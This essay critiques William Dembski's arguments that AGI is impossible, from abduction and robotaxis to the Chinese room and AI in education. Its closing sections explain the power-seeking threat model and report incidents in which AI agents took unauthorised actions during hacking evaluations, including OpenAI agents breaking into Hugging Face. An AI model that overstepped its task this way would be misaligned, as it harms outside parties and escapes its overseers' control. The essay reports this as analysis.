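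In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport reviews a book by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that AGI is impossible because no known mathematics can model a system as complex as the brain. Rapaport replies that this shows at most a practical impossibility, which a new method could remove. He says a logical impossibility needs a proof, like Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport also notes that a literature on abductive logic has existed since the 1990s.

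Dembski's statement that "we have no clue" described what programmers knew in 2021, and it assumed that someone would have to write the rules of relevance by hand. He said the knowledge had to be "painstakingly programmed", even in programs that play Go. But AlphaZero had mastered Go without any programmed strategy more than three years earlier.

Dembski's prediction that machines cannot perform abduction has aged worse than his other predictions about what they cannot do. Language models learn from text which explanations people take seriously, even though nobody writes those rules down. Decoding an old letter is a good example of abduction, because the solver has to guess the writer's system and then check whether it explains the symbols. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested something closer to scientific judgment in *TasteVal*. On eight open-ended problems in AI research, Claude Opus 5.5 designed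 the experiments and drew the conclusions while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. A model that could not tell relevant hypotheses from irrelevant ones would have wasted its experiments.

### Making the environment easier

Dembski suspects that some of AI's successes come from changing the task. He takes an example from Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk. Tesla's software kept failing on a difficult road in the Los Angeles area. After several attempts to improve it, the engineers arranged for someone to paint lane markers on the road, and the car could then drive it. Dembski credits the paint for this success, and fears that governments will rebuild whole road networks this way, with perfect markings and electronic sensors, and then ban human drivers from them. Robert Marks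 calls such a road system a "virtual railroad". Dembski contrasts it with the back roads of West Virginia, and with Moldova, where a guide explained that drivers use "eye contact" to settle who goes first.

People also drive better with lane markers, and engineers designed most roads for cars long before computers drove them. Still, Dembski proposes a fair test, which is to put the machine into an environment where people already work and see whether it does better.

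Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has come closest to passing this test. Its cars give more than half a million rides a week, sharing the streets with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and cities did not have to rebuild those streets for them. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

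Waymo's cars do rely on a kind of railroad, but it is in the software. They operate only in areas the company has mapped in detail, and remote staff can advise a car that gets stuck. Maps go out of date, however. In November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Most human drivers would have understood why the police were blocking the road, using much the same skill as they would to read a Moldovan driver's eyes.

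Rapaport anticipated that driverless cars might have fewer of the kinds of accidents people have but introduce new kinds. He wrote that they should be judged by the total number of serious accidents. By that measure, Waymo's cars outperform people where they operate, but nobody knows yet how they would do in rural West Virginia.

The evidence from table tennis is clearer. In 2024 Dembski discussed a popular computer-generated video of a robot playing a top human player. He said the makers had to fake it because "AI robots are unable to play a decent game of table tennis". That August, *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio et al., 2024), from Google DeepMind, described a robot arm that won 13 of 29 matches. It beat all the beginners and lost to all the advanced players.

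Sony's robot Ace later performed much better. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that in April 2025 Ace could beat elite players but not professionals. Between February and April 2026, it beat seven ranked professionals, including world number 26 Miyuu Kihara, under official competition rules.

Dembski's suspicion about altered environments does have some basis here. Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026) reports that Ace uses nine cameras placed around the court. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that rallied with Ding in August using ten cameras mounted around the table and none of its own. These robots need a specially equipped room, while a person can play in a garage. But the ball, the rules and the opponents are the same, so the robots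 are not playing the easier game that Dembski had in mind.

### What a machine understands

In *How to Break ChatGPT* (Mind Matters, May 2023), Dembski tried to show that chatbots lack understanding by testing GPT-4 on sentences that refer to themselves. He gave it five, among them "The second sentence has four words" and "This is the fifth sentence", and asked which were true. GPT-4 chose the second, which has six words, and missed the fifth. A reader pointed out that anything with six words also has four, and Dembski added this to the article. When the reader changed the wording to "exactly four words", ChatGPT gave a worse answer, that the only true sentence was the question "Is this sentence true?"

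Google's chatbot did no better in Mind Matters' *Moving On to Breaking Google's Bard* (2023). It counted 30 words as 36, then stated that 36 was more than 400.

Dembski called the problem "Gödelian". In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with explicit rules and enough arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Dembski takes this to mean that a formal system cannot step outside itself, while people have a power of "self-transcendence". But Gödel proved his result by constructing a statement of arithmetic that refers to itself, so formal systems are capable of self-reference. The chatbots failed at counting words, which a program of a few lines can do. Turing also pointed out in 1950 that nobody had proved that the human mind is free of such limits.

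Dembski said the errors showed that ChatGPT was "just a big Chinese room", referring to a thought experiment that John Searle published in 1980. *Thought experiment 1* (Edmonds, 2024) describes it. You sit in a locked room, and someone slips a note in Chinese under the door. You can't read it, but a manual tells you which symbols to send back. Your replies look to a reader outside like those of a Chinese speaker, yet you don't understand any of the Chinese. Searle concluded that following rules for symbols is not enough for understanding. A common reply is that you are only one part of the system, and the whole room might understand. Searle answered that you could memorise the manual and still not know what the symbols mean.

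The Chinese room gives good answers whether or not Searle is right, so a chatbot's bad answers cannot be evidence that it is a Chinese room. Searle's argument concerns what goes on inside a machine and does not limit what the machine can do. A contributor to *Dembski's critique of cognitive science* (2007), a blog discussion of one of Dembski's earlier pieces, had already made this distinction, writing that computational theories of mind cannot explain the experience that accompanies behaviour but may explain the behaviour itself perfectly well.

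Dembski's favourite thought experiment has the same limitation. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out any computation. It has a tape of zeros and ones and a head that moves along the tape, changing them according to fixed rules. Dembski imagines replacing the tape with an unlimited number of doors, open for one and closed for zero, which people open and close as the rules require. If human minds are computations, the right pattern of moving doors would experience sharing a glass of wine with someone it loves. He finds this "bonkers", and many people would agree.

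It is also hard to see how electrical signals among brain cells could add up to that experience, so the intuition counts against any physical account of the mind. Dembski would welcome that, since he rejects materialism. But then the argument is about materialism, and it gives no special reason to doubt that machines could have the experience. It also doesn't show any limit on what machines can do. If the doors carried out the same computation as a chess program, they would play the same moves, only very slowly.

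Dembski also relies on Michael Denton, a biochemist who argued in a 1998 debate with Ray Kurzweil that organisms can do things no machine can, such as copy themselves, change form as they develop and regrow lost parts. Some microorganisms can be cut into random fragments that each form a tiny complete organism, and Denton asked his audience to imagine a jumbo jet doing the same. But these abilities have little to do with intelligence. Bacteria reproduce without thinking, and people are intelligent even though they can't regrow a lost leg as a newt can.

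Denton's point about the brain is more relevant. He argued that single neurons are too complex for us to understand or model adequately, and Dembski adds that no computer we can envision could simulate one. Rapaport answers a similar claim by distinguishing emulation, which copies how a system works in detail, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. AGI, in the sense of matching human abilities, needs only simulation, just as AlphaZero plays better chess than any grandmaster without modeling a grandmaster's neurons.

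### The concessions of January 2026

In 2021 Dembski still treated understanding as something that tests could detect. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his Mind Matters review of Larson's book, he wrote that computers were nowhere near passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in written conversation. He also wrote that they did no better than chance on Winograd schemas, which are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader must work out what "it" refers to. The second claim was already out of date. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan et al., 2023) records that several systems had passed 90% by 2019.

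In his January 2026 essay for Mind Matters, Dembski writes that both problems had "seemed insurmountable" but that AI has now surmounted them. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had been told to adopt a persona. Dembski does not qualify his concession, but Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, cautions that there is no single Turing test and that an expert who probes for weaknesses is harder to fool than someone having a friendly chat.

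Dembski now locates the difference between people and machines in understanding. LLMs can state that snow is white, he writes, but they don't know "deep down" what that means. He calls their knowledge "not metaphysical but instrumental" and compares them to a dictionary, which is useful although it knows nothing, and whose knowledge comes from the people who compiled it. But a dictionary can't answer a question its compilers never considered, and he grants in the same essay that LLMs can answer questions well enough that we would think a person who gave the same answers knew the subject.

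This position is easier to defend than the one he held in 2021, but it predicts much less. His earlier position implied that understanding would show up in test results, so a new model could prove him wrong, and several did. If what machines lack is metaphysical, no test result counts against him, but he also has no grounds for predicting which task a machine will fail at next.

It also leaves his definition of AGI ambiguous. If the "cognitive ability" that a machine has to match means what a mind can do, instrumental knowledge might be enough, and Rapaport sees no scientific reason why AI cannot match that ability, except possibly for conscious experience. The 2024 essay instead requires AGI to be conscious, because it must match people "in every respect". On that reading, even if a machine without consciousness did all human mental work better than people do, Dembski could still correctly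 say that nobody had built AGI.

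## The AGI idol and the dangers Dembski sees in AI

Dembski thinks belief in AGI does harm even if nobody ever builds it. He calls AGI an idol, which he defines as a lesser thing that people revere at the expense of a greater one. Here the lesser thing is technology, and the greater is humanity and ultimately God. He models the idea on a passage in Isaiah about a craftsman who fells a tree, cooks over part of the wood, carves the rest into a god and worships it. The carving has no power of its own, but the craftsman's belief in it misleads him. In the same way, Dembski writes, AGI's power as an idol lies in "the faith that it is attainable".

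Dembski sees harm in the AGI idol because people who expect machines to equal them come to see themselves as machines. He counts hope for a new technology as idolatry only when it has turned into religious zeal. As evidence of this zeal, he cites reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led colleagues in chanting "Feel the AGI!" and that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called AGI a "magic intelligence in the sky".

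These examples show that some of the people building AI talk about it religiously, but not that they think less of humanity. Someone who fears AGI because it might kill everyone still values human life. A religious tone also doesn't settle whether a belief is true. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complains in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the loudest warnings about AI in 2023 and 2024 used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", but he takes the risks seriously.

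Dembski briefly asks what would happen to the idol if AGI did arrive. He compares the case to a cult that worships superior aliens who then land on Earth, and sets it aside for lack of evidence. But the answer matters to both of his accusations against believers. He says they revere a machine too much, which could be true even if the machine works, just as people can overvalue money. He also says the idol is a fraud and they are deluded, which is true only if his separate arguments that AGI is impossible succeed.

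By January 2026 he had softened the first accusation. In his Mind Matters essay he wrote that AI can be an idol "but doesn't have to be", since people can make an idol of anything by giving it too much importance.

### How much depends on God

Dembski describes the 2024 essay as "principally a philosophical and scientific critique" that uses religious themes as a lens. That fits its sections on data and neural networks, but the idol argument relies on a ranking he calls the "order of being". Blaise Pascal built a calculating machine that may have done some arithmetic better than he could, but nobody would rank it above Pascal. Isaac Newton surpassed his teacher Isaac Barrow, but Barrow hadn't created him.

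Dembski can think of only three main cases in which people say that a creation exceeds its creator in this sense. The first is Satan, a creature who tried to take God's place. The second is Darwinian evolution, in which a lifeless universe produces conscious beings who can then direct evolution themselves. The third is AGI, which would surpass its human makers.

The list is evidence against AGI only for readers who reject Darwinian evolution, as Dembski does. Most biologists think unguided processes produced minds, so for them the second case is a counterexample to the idea that a creator's rank limits what it can create.

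Dembski's alternative argument for the limit is that no machine can equal God, and therefore none can equal people, who bear God's image. But this doesn't follow, because something could fall far short of God and still surpass people. Even a theist would need a further argument, as Turing showed in his reply to the religious objection.

Much of the practical advice survives without any theology. An atheist can agree that people shouldn't surrender their time and judgment to a product.

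### Overlords and fakes

Elon Musk considers AGI a greater threat to humanity than nuclear weapons. Dembski replied in 2024 that this worry "loses some urgency because AGI does not appear to be imminent". His reassurance depends on AGI not arriving, because he doesn't argue that an AGI would be safe. In an aside, he imagines one too absorbed in itself to bother destroying humanity, but adds that it might kill everyone to avoid being distracted.

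Dembski was more definite in *Debunking the Hype of Artificial General Intelligence*, a Mind Matters interview with the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor. He doesn't expect conscious machines like those in *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* to take over. "If there are overlords, it will be people pulling strings", he said, comparing them to the Wizard of Oz behind his curtain.

These remarks come from a conversation recorded in early 2024, which also ends the podcast that Mind Matters released in May 2025. The date is inferred from Dembski's comment that LLMs have made their mark in the last year and a half and his reference to Kurzweil's 2024 book as this year's. His remark that human intelligence is on a different scale of being comes from the same recording.

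Dembski also predicts that people will use AI to fake the arrival of AGI. His example is the computer-generated table tennis video. One older precedent is the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing "machine" first shown in 1770 that had a human player hidden inside. Dembski advises checking how such feats are actually produced.

That is sensible, but a sceptic also needs a way to recognise a machine that isn't a fake. One way is to ask for something no hidden person could have supplied. A concealed chess master could operate the Turk, but a hidden person could have faked OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture only by proving the conjecture themselves.

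### The dangers he accepts

Dembski takes several present-day dangers seriously. He writes that social media companies use upsetting and titillating material to keep people on their sites, and he compares the lost hours to a blood sacrifice. Another danger is that people become emotionally attached to chatbots. People already confided in ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist mainly by rephrasing what they typed. Modern chatbots are far more convincing, but their users still aren't talking to anyone, and Dembski calls it "perverse" and "soul destroying" to relate to chatbots as if they were people.

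To test how often chatbots get things wrong, Dembski also asked GPT-4 for 25 cases of academic research misconduct since 2000. Seven of the people it named were innocent or could not reasonably be charged on the evidence, and one of the seven had accused somebody else. He concludes that users should "verify first and only then trust", but admits that checking is slow and that websites competing to publish quickly have little reason to do it.

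False output also gives power to whoever trains the model. Dembski argues that if the training text contains conflicting accounts of a theft, the choices of a few people at a company determine which account the model is more likely to produce.

Dembski fears that people will lose skills and then become dependent on those who control the machines. In his words, "we will undermatch ourselves with machines". He rejects a universal basic income, which he sees as a plan for keeping idle people quiet, and expects displaced workers to find new jobs, just as farm workers did. About 40% of Americans lived on farms in 1900, and about 1% do now. But those workers moved into jobs that machines could not do. A machine that matched all human abilities could do the new jobs too, so his expectation also depends on AGI being impossible.

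Dembski's most interesting warning concerns automated systems that people cannot call back. In the 1964 film *Fail Safe*, an American bomber crew sets out by mistake to attack Moscow, and the pilot has orders to ignore any appeal to turn around, even from his wife or the president, because an enemy might imitate their voices. Dembski doesn't mention this reason, but it means that a precaution against fakes, his other great worry, keeps people from calling the crew back.

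His other main example is the DAO, an investment fund that ran on self-executing contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2016 a hacker exploited a flaw in it and took 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million. Dembski doesn't mention that people regained control, though only through a disruptive collective decision. Most of the Ethereum community agreed to rewrite the shared ledger and return the money, while a minority kept the old one, whose coins became a separate currency.

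Dembski's first two guidelines are to prefer connections with people to connections with machines, and to improve education so that machines remain servants. His model is chess, where computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s but players still prefer to compete against each other. The number of grandmasters has grown from about 80 in 1972 to nearly 2,000, partly because players train with the programs. He also recommends periods of "fasting" from technology, and suggests that parents and teachers could use third-party software to block intimate conversations and any other topic they choose.

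Dembski's advice here is mostly for people who use AI. He says almost nothing about what the companies that build it should have to do, even though he blames them for much of the harm.

### The exchange with Doug Smith

The 2024 essay ends by praising a Silicon Valley school that keeps computers out of the classroom until about seventh grade. On 4 October 2025, Dembski posted a proposal on Substack for bringing AI into education, which reappeared in November as *A Non-Transhumanist Vision for AI in Education*. He argued that schools could use AI to build skills, rather than banning it or letting students cheat with it. He listed ten possibilities, from correcting pronunciation to teaching students to compose in several voices like Bach.

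Doug Smith, a software developer who writes about screen addiction, published a three-part reply in December. In the first part, Mind Matters' *Why I Respectfully Disagree With Bill Dembski on AI in Education*, he argued that companies design chatbots to form relationships with users, and that mathematicians tend to miss the danger because they see only the math. In the last part, Mind Matters' *The serious limitations on what AI can do in education* (2025), he reviewed the ten proposals. He accepted a narrow pronunciation tool that wasn't a chatbot and gave a "maybe" to software for sight-reading and memory training. He opposed using chatbots for creative writing, debate coaching or lessons in empathy.

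Dembski replied in January with "Anti-AI Absolutism", a title that slightly exaggerates Smith's position. The most useful part addresses a dilemma that Smith had taken from the economist Gary Smith: if you know the answer, you don't need an LLM, and if you don't, you can't trust one. Dembski answers that people recognise more than they can recall, and that current models provide links for checking. This works well for an adult trying to remember a book's author, but less well for a child new to a subject, who has nothing to recognise and may not know which links to believe.

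For that reason Dembski wants teachers to supervise, and to set some writing, mathematics and factual tests without AI. But he also argues that LLMs would help most in schools where teachers can't write well. Those teachers would then have to judge the LLM's advice.

Dembski conceded the most on his suggestion that a small wearable device might monitor brain states and show when a student's attention was drifting. He had ruled out using it to enforce conformity. Smith pointed to Chinese classrooms where children wear headbands that track their brain activity. Dembski agreed that such devices probably reward sitting still and looking attentive, and mentioned a boy whose parents beat him when his scores fell. He still thinks they might help in research or in occasional, private use.

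Neither man had long-term evidence on how students do. Dembski expects classroom results to show who is right, and says AI is worth using only where it helps.

### Wrong goals without consciousness

Dembski rules out machine overlords that are conscious and want to rule, but the main argument for catastrophic risk doesn't assume such machines. Developers train a system by rewarding results, and it may learn to pursue a goal they didn't intend. Money, computing power and freedom from interruption are useful for almost any goal, so a system much more capable than people could take them and harm people in the process.

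In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with a skyscraper built over an ant heap: "we're not trying to kill the ants". The builders need the site, and the ants are in the way. Yudkowsky makes no claim here about what the machine feels or where it stands in the order of being.

Critics can question whether trained systems will have stable long-term goals, or whether any system could become too powerful for people to stop. Dembski's points about consciousness don't support either doubt. His claim that machines cannot produce anything new would support the second if true, but the proofs and the attack on HAWK are strong evidence against it.

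Dembski's own fiction comes surprisingly close to Yudkowsky's argument. *Requiem for an Artificial Superintelligence* (Dembski, 2026) tells the story of Elliot Pryce, a battery and robot tycoon who uploads his mind to a computer after AGI arrives. Superintelligences compete for electricity, cooling and computing power. Pryce deletes his rivals and lets much of humanity die of neglect. He regards all this as "efficiency", not cruelty. Alone and bored, he finally shuts himself down.

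The villain, Pryce, is an uploaded man, which fits Dembski's belief that the danger comes from people. But the competition for resources would be just as deadly if Pryce had never been human. Dembski appears to have written nothing more about AI risk, alignment or regulation since the story was published in March.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident tests Dembski's claim about people pulling strings.

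Dembski could reply that people built these agents, gave them a hacking task and failed to contain them. That is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible. But nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the image of a hidden operator doesn't fit, and Dembski's warning about systems that escape human control fits much better.

Similar behaviour has occurred outside OpenAI's test. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "AI"*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. The incidents show that software, conscious or not, can pursue a task in harmful ways its developers never chose, though none amounted to a takeover.

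One can doubt forecasts of superintelligence without setting a fixed limit on machines. In their November 2026 essay, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They don't assume that this leads to superintelligence, and they expect the pace of human and organisational change to determine how soon AI transforms society. A new mathematical proof by AI would not contradict their position, whereas Dembski has had to give up some of his earlier claims as models improved. They also go beyond his advice to families and schools, calling for institutional reform and for making society more resilient to the harm AI may do.
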